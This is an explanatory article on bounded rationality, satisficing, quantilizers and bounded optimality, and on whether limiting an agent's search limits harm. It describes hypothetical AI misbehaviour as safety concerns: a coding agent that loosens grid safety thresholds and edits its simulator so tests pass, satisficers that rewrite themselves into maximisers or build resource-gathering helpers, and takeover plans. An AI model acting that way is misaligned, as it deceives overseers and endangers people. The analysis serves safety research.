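# Bounded Rationality in Agents, and Whether Limits on Search Limit Outcomes

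## Ideal agents, bounded agents and the question of guarantees

Bounded rationality is the study of decision-making by agents with limited information and limited computing power. The economist Herbert Simon set out the field's programme in 1955. Economic theory at the time described a decision-maker who surveys every option and picks the best one. Simon wanted to replace this account with one in which behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that organisms really have. The term has since spread well beyond economics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies it to a wide range of theories that depart from perfect rationality, including theories of how agents decide and of how they should.

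AI safety researchers use the same models to study whether limiting an agent's search also limits its effects. An agent that searches very hard for a high score may find a harmful way to get one, but a choice between two buttons is enough to show that limited search doesn't by itself guarantee limited effects. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes the inference without qualification: "If optimization is limited, the risk is contained." The inference may hold with further premises. Stating them takes some vocabulary, beginning with the ideal that bounded agents fall short of.

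### The ideal agent

Suppose an agent has to choose one action from a set. Each action may lead to several outcomes, with probabilities the agent can state, and a utility function gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility. A coin flip between utilities of 0 and 10 is worth 5, so the maximiser prefers it to a sure 4 and is indifferent between it and a sure 5. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) points out that the spread of the results makes no difference to such an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing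 theory of instrumental rationality and sets out standing objections to it, including that some goods share no common scale. Bounded rationality raises a separate difficulty, since one can accept the ideal and still deny that any agent could meet it.

Most problems call for more than one action. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation, possibly at random. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses a very general form, in which the policy takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards and returns probabilities for the next action.

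Rewards that arrive at different times need a common scale, and the usual one is discounting. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, define the value of a policy as the expected discounted sum, scaled so that it stays in the range of a single reward:

V = (1 − γ) × E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

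With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and everything after the first 459 steps makes up less than 1% of the total weight. Cohen and colleagues call this kind of cut-off the effective horizon. It describes what the agent cares about rather than how far ahead it can think, so an ideal agent with a short effective horizon still plans perfectly within it.

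Regret is the shortfall of an agent's result against a stated comparison. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, add up the gap over K repeated attempts, or episodes:

R(K) = Σ [V(best) − V(πₖ)]

Here πₖ is the agent's policy in episode k, and "best" means the best policy among those that respect a safety limit. Ebtekar and Cohen instead compare their agent with the best of several trusted mentors. An agent with low regret against a weak mentor may still have high regret against the best possible policy, so one needs to know the comparison to interpret a regret figure. Theorists usually aim for regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, because the average regret per episode then shrinks towards zero.

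The discussion so far has taken the utility function as given. In practice, the designer of an artificial agent has to write one down or train one from data. The result is a proxy utility, the score the agent works with, and it seldom matches the true utility, which is what the designer cares about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes raise its score but also increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

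### Why exact maximisation is out of reach

The simplest way to maximise is to score every policy and keep the best. This works when there are few policies, which is rare. Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no decisions and sees one of two signals after each. Across these decisions it can face 1,023 different signal histories, so it has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. Some problems have a structure that makes scoring every policy unnecessary. Ortega and colleagues note that efficient methods exist for a fully known Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They know of no efficient exact method when the process is unknown or the agent sees only part of the state.

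Thinking also takes time, and the world changes while an agent thinks. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, conclude that no agent acts optimally at every instant, except in trivial environments. A more modest ideal is an agent that eventually works out which action would have been best when it started deliberating. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

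Ortega and colleagues object to having an agent maximise utility minus a penalty for thinking, because the result is just another utility function. Maximising it also takes computation, which calls for another round of reasoning about how to reason, and each round is typically harder than the one before.

Choosing well can be hard even when there are few options. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studies an agent that chooses from a fixed, finite list of actions after seeing one signal about which of finitely many states it is in. The agent knows the process that generates the signal, but has to work out for itself how likely the signal was in each state. Liu proves that no efficient procedure gives the best choice for every such process, unless one action is best in every state and the signal can be ignored. The proof builds a hard counting problem into the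 signal. Which of two actions is better depends on whether a logical formula is true for more than half of its inputs, so an agent that always chose correctly would also solve the counting problem. Two possible signals are enough to make the problem this hard. If the agent must do well after every signal, it is also intractable to guarantee any approximation better than the agent could get by ignoring the signal. These are worst-case results and rest on standard unproved assumptions of complexity theory. Liu also shows that sampling gives good approximate choices when the number of possible signals is modest and the agent may occasionally fail.

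Leonard Savage, who laid down the principles of modern Bayesian decision theory, held that it is valid only in a "small world", where one can always look before one leaps. *Making decisions in large worlds* accepts that restriction and argues that rational choice in larger worlds needs something beyond the theory.

### What a bound can restrict

Models of bounded rationality place different limits on agents. A bound on computation caps the time, memory or number of steps that go into a decision. Simon's satisficing, which means stopping at a good-enough option, reduces computation, and Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality concerns the best program for a given machine. A bound on depth caps how far ahead the agent plans. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a bounded agent by a failure rate and a maximum goal depth. The agent's chance of success must stay within a stated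 margin of the best possible for goals up to that depth, but the definition sets no requirement for deeper goals.

A bound on the strength of selection caps how far an agent's choices can depart from a base distribution, the probabilities with which it would choose each option by default. It need not limit how long the agent thinks. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top-scoring few per cent of such a distribution, are the best-known example. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents the strength of selection by a single number, the agent's optimising power. This number, the agent's value function and an initial distribution over states of the world together determine the distribution that the agent brings about.

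The remaining kind of bound restricts the hypotheses an agent can consider or the policies it can choose among. A neural network of fixed design can represent only some functions. Maier and colleagues divide a trained model's shortfall into three parts: approximation error, which comes from what the network cannot represent; estimation error, which comes from imperfect data; and optimisation error, which comes from training that stops short of the best available setting. Longer training can reduce the optimisation error but not the approximation error.

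An agent can be tightly bounded in one respect and unbounded in another. For example, a game program that examines every line of play three moves deep is severely limited in how far it looks ahead but not in how it chooses, since it always picks the highest-scoring line.

### Good decisions and harmless decisions

A theorem about a bounded agent may give a quality guarantee or a safety guarantee. A quality guarantee is a lower bound on the agent's performance, measured by a stated utility, or an upper bound on its regret. A safety guarantee is an upper bound on the probability or expected size of harm, including harm that the agent's utility leaves out. Neither guarantee implies the other, though they are easy to confuse.

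Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can be asymptotically optimal without being safe. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy converges to the best value attainable from its current position. To guarantee this, the agent has to keep trying everything, because any untested action might lead to a better strategy. They prove that if no course of action brings near-maximal rewards forever, then under the strong version of this guarantee, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or move permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could not destroy itself. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy available from that state would do better.

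It is easier to make an agent safe if it doesn't also have to perform well. In Marklund and colleagues' energy-grid example, a coding agent that does nothing leaves the operator's human staff running the grid as before. The agent adds no harm and no benefit, and its regret relative to a competent, careful agent grows for as long as it stays idle.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a proxy score that differs from the human evaluation by at most ε for every policy. Under the human evaluation, the policy with the highest proxy score then falls short of the best policy by at most 2ε, because its proxy score may be up to ε too high and the best policy's up to ε too low. This bound covers only what the human evaluation measures, so if that evaluation omits a critical constraint, the chosen policy can violate the constraint and still meet the bound.

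For this reason some recent work proves the two guarantees separately. Besides regret, Zuo and colleagues track the total amount by which cost exceeds a safety threshold, and a step below the threshold does not cancel one above it. Regret is measured against the best safe policy, so an agent that breaks the limit to earn more reward lowers its regret while adding to its violations. Their algorithm keeps both totals to roughly the square root of the number of episodes in the worst case, so it does commit some violations while it learns. Ebtekar and Cohen prove one theorem that caps their agent's regret against its mentors. They also prove that if a short rule can describe an event, the agent's optimising policy never triggers it before a mentor has, which makes the agent safe only if the mentors are.

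### A choice between two buttons

For example, a very small agent might have to choose between two buttons. The left-hand button prints a page and scores 1. The right-hand button prints a slightly neater page and scores 2, but it also opens the gates of a dam above a town, which the score doesn't count. The agent compares the two scores and presses the right-hand button.

This search is tiny by any ordinary count. The agent compared two policies once, looking one step ahead under a single hypothesis about the world, and the outcome is a flood. The work needed to pick an option has no fixed relation to the option's effects, so a small search does not by itself limit how large those effects can be.

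The reference site Arbital makes the same distinction between limited effort and limited impact. Its article *Mild optimization* describes an AI whose job is to paint one car pink, and warns that a solution it found without trying very hard might still turn whole galaxies into pink cars. *Task (AI goal)* describes an enchanted broomstick that has to fill a cauldron at least 90% full with at least 95% probability, a modest target that it could meet by flooding the workshop.

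The button example also suggests what a repair would need. Had the agent tossed a fair coin, the town would have flooded half the time. Search only doubled that chance, from one half to one, so much of the danger was there before any search began. Suppose instead that the default is a careful operator who presses the button that floods the town once in a million times. The same single comparison then multiplies the chance of a flood by a million. Counting comparisons can't distinguish these cases, but measuring how far the agent departs from the default can. One such measure is KL divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions, which is 1 bit for the coin and about 20 bits for the operator.

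### The argument in four premises

So the unqualified inference fails, and the question is which added premises repair it. These four together carry the argument from limited search to limited harm:

1. Completeness: the bound covers all the optimisation behind the decision.
2. Safe default: what the agent does with little search is acceptable.
3. Transmission: limited search can raise the chance or size of harm only by a limited, known amount.
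4. Persistence: the bound survives repetition, self-modification and delegation.

In the two-button example, a complete count would include the agent's own comparison and any process that selected which buttons to put on the panel.

Marklund and colleagues adopt a form of the safe-default premise when they call the performance of a policy with no information about the world "useless but benign". Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of a heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely to be fine, and then asks where such "trusted" distributions come from.

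Quantilizers provide a quantitative version of the transmission premise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which presents Jessica Taylor's work, reports that an agent choosing at random from the top 10% of a base distribution has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base distribution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a looser intuition behind such proposals, that an agent needs more optimisation pressure to discover how to game its reward than to discover the behaviour its designers want. The same work expects a general cap on optimisation to reduce performance considerably, but that concern is about quality, and the transmission premise could still be true.

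Persistence is the premise that the limit continues to hold after a single decision, both over a long series of ordinary decisions and when the agent rewrites itself or builds another AI. Arbital gives the example of an agent that accepts any good-enough plan and can rewrite itself. Replacing itself with a maximiser may well be a good-enough plan, and so may building a second AI to do the work.

To illustrate how the premises combine, suppose the default behaviour causes a certain harm once in a million decisions, and the bound lets search multiply this chance by at most ten. The chance of harm is then at most one in 100,000 per decision. The safe-default premise supplies the one in a million, and transmission supplies the factor of ten. Completeness means that no optimisation left out of the count has multiplied the risk again. If persistence keeps the same ceiling in place for a thousand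 decisions, including those of any successor the agent builds, the chance of harm over the whole run is at most one in a hundred.

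## Satisficing: stopping at a good-enough option

### An aspiration level in place of a maximum

Someone selling a house might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon calls this cut-off the aspiration level, a term he borrows from psychology. The seller considers offers as they arrive and accepts the first satisfactory one. A seller who accepts $16,000 doesn't learn whether someone would have offered $25,000 a week later.

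Under Simon's general rule, an agent first looks for a set of outcomes that would all be satisfactory, then for an action whose possible outcomes all fall in that set. Such an action guarantees a satisfactory outcome, provided the agent has overlooked nothing the action could lead to. The rule can greatly reduce the effort of searching. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions, where eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Looking only for a clearly won position left fewer than 100 lines to examine.

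The rule also works for goods that have no common scale. Someone comparing jobs can set one aspiration level for salary and another for climate, and take the first job that meets both.

A satisfactory option may not exist, or the agent may not find it. Simon suggests that the agent then lowers its aspiration level or considers a wider set of options. When satisfactory options are easy to find, the aspiration level rises. This matters for the persistence premise because the agent becomes more demanding as search becomes easier.

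A second paper, in 1956, introduced the word "satisficing" and applied the idea to a creature foraging for scarce food. *Simon’s satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the 1956 model, illustrates how much the forager's success depends on how far it can see and how directly it moves.

### When a maximiser follows the same rule

A stopping rule of this kind can also come from exact maximisation. Suppose offers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each draw costs 0.02, and the agent wants the highest expected value after costs. If it already holds an offer z, one more draw improves on z by an average of

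∫ (x − z) dx from z to 1 = (1 − z)²/2.

Another draw is worth its cost as long as the expected gain exceeds 0.02. The gain equals the cost when (1 − z)² = 0.04, so the best threshold is z = 0.8. One offer in five meets this threshold, so the agent expects to make 5 draws at a total cost of 0.1. The accepted offer averages 0.9, so the expected net payoff is 0.8.

| Threshold | Expected draws | Average offer accepted | Net of search costs |
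|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level of 0.8 behaves exactly like this maximiser until the cost of a draw changes. If a draw costs only 0.005, the maximiser raises its threshold to 0.9 and doubles its expected search, and as the cost approaches zero its threshold approaches 1. The satisficer still accepts the first offer above 0.8. Search costs are therefore a poor substitute for a fixed stopping point if computing is likely to get cheaper.

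In an appendix, Simon works out the maximising version of the house seller's problem. The best acceptance price on any day equals the expected sale price if the seller turns down that day's offers and sets the best prices from then on. (In the uniform example, both the threshold and the value of continuing are 0.8.) But to calculate this price, the seller needs almost complete information about the distribution of future offers. Simon's central argument is that real organisms generally don't know such things, including how much they would have to give up to discover more options. A real seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts.

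### Satisficing regret

How well does an agent do if it stops at good enough? The modern answers mostly concern bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, and learns their average rewards only by trying them. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, measure the agent against a target that lies a distance D below the best attainable reward R*:

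SRegret = E[Σ γᵗ (R* − D − Rₜ)]

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. Ordinary discounted regret equals this satisficing regret plus D/(1 − γ), which is the regret added by accepting a lower target. With γ = 0.99, a target 0.1 below the best adds 10 points.

Aiming for a good-enough option can still yield more total reward. Russo and Van Roy consider a very large number of arms, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. No method is likely to find the best arm quickly, since the chance of having tried it after t tries is at most t divided by the number of arms. Thompson sampling picks each arm with the probability that it is the best. With infinitely many arms, it keeps trying new ones because a better one always exists. Its expected discounted regret is 1/(2(1 − γ)), or 50 for a discount factor γ of 0.99. A satisficing version stops at the first arm within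 ε of the maximum, which takes about 1/ε tries. With ε = 0.1, it rejects nine arms on average, losing about 0.55 on each, and then loses an average of 0.05 per step. Its total discounted regret is less than 10.

Their general theorem explains the gain in terms of information:

SRegret ≤ √(Γ × I / (1 − γ²))

The quantity I is the amount of information the agent needs to identify its satisficing action, and Γ measures how much reward it gives up for each unit of that information. Identifying the best of a million arms, when each is equally likely to be the best, takes about 20 bits, while identifying the first arm within 0.1 of the best takes about 4.7 bits, even if there are infinitely many arms.

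A designer often knows what level is good enough without knowing how far it lies below the best. For example, an operator may need a cloud service to answer 99% of requests within a time limit. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, therefore use a fixed threshold and add up the shortfalls below it. Their algorithm runs an ordinary learning method for a while, then picks at random one of the options, or arms, that the method tried. It tests this arm a set number of times and keeps using it as long as a cautious estimate of its average reward stays above the threshold. When the estimate drops below, the algorithm starts another round.

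If at least one arm beats the threshold, the expected total shortfall stays below a constant, however long the agent runs. The constant grows as the threshold approaches the best arm's reward, so an agent whose aspiration level is just below the maximum can accumulate a large shortfall while learning. If no arm is good enough, the algorithm keeps the ordinary regret guarantee of the method it started from. Feng and colleagues also show that the average shortfall can be low even when rare runs have very large shortfalls, and they give a modified algorithm that makes such runs much less likely.

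These guarantees all concern quality. They bear on safety in one indirect way, because a satisficing learner can stop experimenting, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything. But regret measures only lost reward, so bounding it doesn't rule out irreversible damage, which a learner can do with the first arm it tries.

### What the threshold leaves open

An aspiration level sets a minimum for the utility that the agent counts, but it doesn't limit anything else. In the two-button example, an agent with an aspiration level of 2 has only one acceptable option, the button that floods the town. If the aspiration level is 1, both buttons are acceptable, and the agent presses whichever it examines first.

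So the order of search can determine whether the outcome is a printed page or a flood. For the house seller, the order depends on when buyers turn up. For a chess player choosing between two winning moves, Simon concedes that "we have no theory that predicts the order" in which the player will examine them. When an artificial agent generates its own options, its search procedure sets the order, which may favour drastic plans or mild ones.

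A satisficer does come with a safety guarantee if it draws its options independently at random from a base distribution. Let q be the share of draws that reach the aspiration level. The option the agent accepts is then a random draw from those that pass, so

P(harm | accepted) = P(harm and pass)/q ≤ P(harm)/q.

The expected number of draws is also 1/q, so such an agent's search can multiply the risk by at most the expected number of draws. If one draw in five passes the threshold, the search multiplies the risk by at most five.

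Limited search does limit harm in this case, but only because the agent samples at random. The careful operator presses the flood button once in a million times. An agent that imitates the operator's presses until it finds one that scores 2 needs a million draws on average, so the length of its search is a sign of the danger. An agent that lists both buttons and checks their scores finds the same button in at most two steps.

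### Capping utility and capping search

Designers can build a good-enough target into an agent in two ways. They can let the agent stop searching and accept any plan whose expected utility reaches the target. Or they can leave the agent to maximise as before, but cap its utility so that results beyond the target add no utility.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) uses the example of an agent whose target is nine paperclips. If its search is capped, the agent is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, because the expected number is then nine. If its utility is capped at nine instead, the same 90% certainty gives an expected utility of only 8.1. The agent can raise this by counting the paperclips again, making spares or guarding the pile. At 99.9% certainty it can still gain 0.009, so it has no reason to stop unless it takes into account the time and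 resources that further precautions use.

An agent with capped search may be more reckless than one with capped utility in gambles with tiny probabilities. A comment on Armstrong's post describes a plan with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is ten, so the plan passes the capped-search agent's test, although it will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent with capped utility values the plan at nearly zero and makes nine paperclips instead.

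Capping utility also removes one motive for drastic action. An agent with unbounded utility may gamble on a 1% chance of seizing enormous resources. A capped agent that is already 99.99% sure of reaching its target would refuse a takeover plan with a 99.9% chance of success. But it would refuse only because the plan is too unreliable, and a more capable agent might find a more reliable one.

### Becoming or building a maximiser

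Armstrong's main argument concerns the kind of agent in Arbital's example, one with capped search that can rewrite itself. Suppose the agent has some strategy that would reach its target for a utility U. A maximiser of U in the same position would do at least as well by U, since it always takes the option with the highest expected value and a satisficer sometimes doesn't:

E[U | a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists]

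If staying a satisficer meets the target, becoming a maximiser meets it too. Becoming a maximiser may also be the easier plan if the rewrite is simpler than the original strategy. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless very well-programmed rules prevent them from becoming maximisers. He allows an exception for cases where other agents penalise maximisers.

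The inequality shows only that the rewrite is acceptable to the agent, which is weaker than the "want" in Armstrong's title. A commenter gave a case where the agent has to rewrite itself to meet its target. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, then ten if it refuses the nine. The agent knows it would accept the nine, since nine is enough, so its expected total is 8.5, below its target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect exactly 9, so the agent can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser.

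The case depends on the agent judging each move separately. A satisficer that chose its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine paperclips, so it would not need to rewrite itself, though in this game it would behave just as a maximiser does. In games where several strategies meet the target, it could still choose a mild one.

Whether a satisficer would often choose to become a maximiser again depends on the order of search. If the agent samples plans at random, the earlier ceiling applies. When one plan in a million creates a maximiser and one in five passes the threshold, the agent has at most a one in 200,000 chance of choosing a plan that creates one. A search that begins with simple plans is more worrying, because "Build something that maximises U" is short to state and passes almost any attainable threshold. Raising the threshold increases the risk, because it eliminates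 modest plans first.

Forbidding self-modification doesn't solve the problem, since the satisficer can still build a helper. As a comment on Armstrong's post points out, the helper may keep gathering resources after the satisficer has enough. The completeness premise then fails along with persistence, because a limit on the satisficer's search doesn't cover the helper's. Formal results on self-modification and on power-seeking by satisficers address how general the problem is.

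### Aiming at a range

The SatisfIA project, which Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives the agent a target range. In *Aspiration-based designs 1*, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) start from the working hypothesis that nobody should let an advanced AI maximise any function of the state of the world, because it may be impossible to write one that is safe to maximise. They give their agents constraints called aspirations. In 2024 they described the work as exploratory and without clear conclusions.

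The project's most developed result is in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024). The agent keeps running totals of several quantities and must bring their expected final values into a set that the user specifies. For example, a shopper might have to buy ten apples or oranges in any mix for at most €1 each. More of a quantity need not always be better.

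In rough outline, an agent with a target for a single quantity first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it can still reach after each action. It can then pick an action by any other criteria it has. If that action would take the expected total out of the target range, the agent randomizes between it and an action that would miss in the opposite direction. Suppose the target is exactly 5, the preferred action can lead to expected totals from 6 to 10, and another action can lead to totals from 0 to 3. The agent takes the preferred action with probability 2/3 and then aims for 6. Otherwise it takes the other action and aims for 3, which makes the overall expected total 5. After each step, the agent updates its target and repeats the procedure from its new situation.

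Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure meets any attainable aspiration in finite environments that never return to an earlier state and whose transition probabilities the agent knows. The proof guarantees quality only on average, so in the example no single run has to produce a total of 5. They suggest favouring actions that reduce the variation between runs.

Safety comes mainly from the agent's freedom to choose among actions that all serve the aspiration. One proposed criterion steers the agent away from states in which it could make the future very unpredictable, by fault or on purpose. Another measures the KL divergence between the agent's behaviour and a default policy, perhaps one learned from people. Dima and colleagues advise against fully minimising any such score and would have the agent choose at random, with a bias towards safer actions. They argue that a random action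 is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way, which is a version of the safe-default premise. They call the criteria heuristic and do not prove an upper bound on the remaining harm.

They do describe one special case that yields a ceiling. The tracked quantities can be events, and the user can require some to be likely and others unlikely. In the two-button example, the aspiration could require at least a 99% chance of printing a page and at most a one-in-a-million chance of opening the dam, and the algorithm would satisfy both conditions. This protects only against events the user has listed, and only if the agent's model gives their probabilities correctly.

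A target range also answers part of Armstrong's argument. A maximiser of U would tend to overshoot the range, so its higher expected U is no longer a reason to build it. The agent could still build a different maximiser, such as one that maximises the chance of landing inside the range. Heitzig and colleagues would hard-code the agent's decision procedure so that training cannot turn it into a maximiser, which excludes designs that consist of a single large neural network. They recognise that such an agent might still cause others to maximise, but a rule against that is beyond the project's current scope.

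## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

A satisficer's aspiration level is only one setting in its program. Russell and Subramanian (1995) observe that work in Simon's tradition found the best aspiration level for certain problems but left the rest of the agent's design fixed. They propose letting the whole program vary, and call an agent bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine.

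### From the best action to the best program

Russell and Subramanian reach this definition after considering perfect rationality, calculative rationality (which their slow chess program meets) and metalevel rationality. A metalevel rational agent chooses its computations as well as its actions, so that each decision turns out as well as possible after accounting for the time and other resources spent on thinking. The statistician I. J. Good called this type II rationality and defined it as maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs".

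Metalevel rationality leaves out the computation needed to choose which computations to run. A chess program with one minute per move would ideally examine only the lines that could change its choice of move, but finding those lines uses up part of the minute. Ortega and colleagues object to this regress, in which each round of reasoning about how to reason calls for another. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) points out that metareasoning also presupposes a particular design, with one level that thinks about the world and another that controls the thinking.

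Bounded optimality needs neither the extra levels nor that design. At each time step, a machine M runs its program l for a fixed number of instructions, takes in an observation and produces an action. If the program is still thinking, the action may be to do nothing. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs l in a class of environments E. The bounded-optimal program is then

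l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M.

Every step of thinking uses the machine's time, including the steps spent deciding what to think about, so V already accounts for all of that time. The designer compares whole programs, so the agent itself doesn't have to optimise anything. The best program may contain a crude rule such as "stop after two seconds", which the agent follows without checking whether a better rule exists.

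A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists. Russell and Subramanian's example is a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of these programs has the best expected results in tournament chess. It doesn't play perfectly, since a program that searched every line to the end would lose on time. Russell (2017) concludes in *Defining Intelligence* that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, and that one can only ask which configuration would do best on average.

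The regress can still return if the designer is short of time. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) recounts the economist Reinhard Selten's argument that optimising under scarce decision time is logically impossible when the problem is unfamiliar. Bounded optimality doesn't refute this argument, because it assumes that somebody knows the class of environments and their probabilities, and has compared the programs beforehand. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, replies to the regress objection by treating optimality as an outside standard. An observer can judge that one way of thinking serves an agent better than another, even if the agent never compares them. Sometimes the observer will judge that the agent shouldn't deliberate at all.

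### Three procedures and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian work out bounded-optimal programs for a simple machine that runs decision procedures one after another. Each procedure recommends an action and has a known run time and quality, where quality is the expected reward from following the recommendation. When the deadline arrives, the machine acts on the highest-quality procedure that has finished. If none has finished, it gets no reward.

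Suppose there are three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. A program that runs all three in order has no answer for the first 2 seconds, an answer of quality 0.2 until second 7, and an answer of quality 0.5 after that. The seven-second procedure would finish at second 14, so it never contributes. The program is worth

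V = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The seven-second procedure run alone gives a better answer, but it meets the deadline only 30% of the time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The five-second procedure alone is also worth 0.25. Running the two-second procedure first provides a fallback answer but delays the better one by two seconds, and with these numbers the gain and the loss cancel out. If the two-second procedure had a quality of 0.3, running it before the five-second procedure would be worth 0.30, more than any single procedure.

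Fallbacks are useful here only because the deadline is uncertain. If the deadline is known, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second of run time carries a fixed penalty, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest quality after subtracting its total time penalty.

### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated mail sorter. A scanner reads the zip code on a letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. If it has no answer by then, the letter goes to a reject bin. They supplied 40 neural networks, with run times from 1 to 40 seconds, and a network with run time t had an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t). Letters arrived at random intervals.

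They showed that some optimal sequence always runs the networks in order of increasing quality. That still leaves 2⁴⁰ sequences, or about a trillion. A method that builds each sequence from the best shorter ones needs only about a million steps.

The best sequence and the best single network both peaked at around six letters a minute, where the sequence earned about 7% more utility on the same hardware. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence's advantage came from rejecting fewer of them, because a quick network in the sequence had an answer ready if the next letter came early. Russell and Subramanian also tested more variable intervals, keeping the average at 20 seconds. The sequence performed about as well as before, and its lead over the best single network grew.

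These results assume that the designer knows how fast and how accurate each network is. If an agent has to learn its procedures, its shortfall also depends on the errors it makes in learning them and in estimating their quality.

### Asymptotic bounded optimality

A slightly faster chip or a different pattern of deadlines can make another program optimal. Computer scientists deal with a similar problem in the theory of algorithms by ignoring constant factors, and Russell and Subramanian do the same for agents. In their worst-case definition, a program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is a constant k such that

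V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n above some n₀.

Here n measures the complexity of an environment, V* is the lowest value the program gets in any environment of that complexity, and kM is a version of the machine that is k times faster or has k times the memory. The program may do worse than a rival on equal hardware, but with a fixed improvement in hardware it does at least as well in all sufficiently complex environments.

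This looser standard allows a universal program that is asymptotically bounded optimal whatever the time pressure. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on. With the three procedures above, it does nothing at first, then runs the two-second procedure twice, then the seven-second procedure.

The universal program needs a machine about four times faster, because doubling the deadline wastes time in two ways. The earlier attempts together can take almost as long as the current one. The current attempt may also be designed for a deadline nearly twice as long as necessary. Each of these costs at most a factor of two. (If the programs in the series are themselves only asymptotically optimal, their own constants multiply the four.)

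On the faster machine, the universal program produces an answer of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one of 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best program on the original machine reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7. With the uniform deadline, the universal program is worth about 0.55 and the original program 0.25. Most of this gain comes from the hardware, since a program designed for the faster machine and this deadline would be worth about 0.58.

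The universal program also needs a way to stop. A signal at the deadline is enough. If there is no deadline but delay makes an answer less valuable, Russell and Subramanian give the program an aspiration level, equal to the quality that the best program would reach given that loss, and it stops at the first answer that meets it. This makes the program a satisficer with a threshold that somebody has calculated for it. Its own design sets no upper limit on search, so without a signal or a threshold it would keep doubling its search.

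### Charging for computation

Good's type II rationality suggests another way to restrain an agent, which is to put a price on each computation and let the agent decide how many to buy. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, study an agent that can run simulations at a cost c each, or stop and take the action that currently looks best. If it stops after N simulations, and μᵢ is then its estimate of the utility of action i, it aims to maximise

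E[max μᵢ − cN]

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for that computation and any that follow. *Learning to select computations* (2017) models the choice of what to compute as a Markov decision process. Its states are the agent's beliefs, and its actions are the available computations plus the decision to stop.

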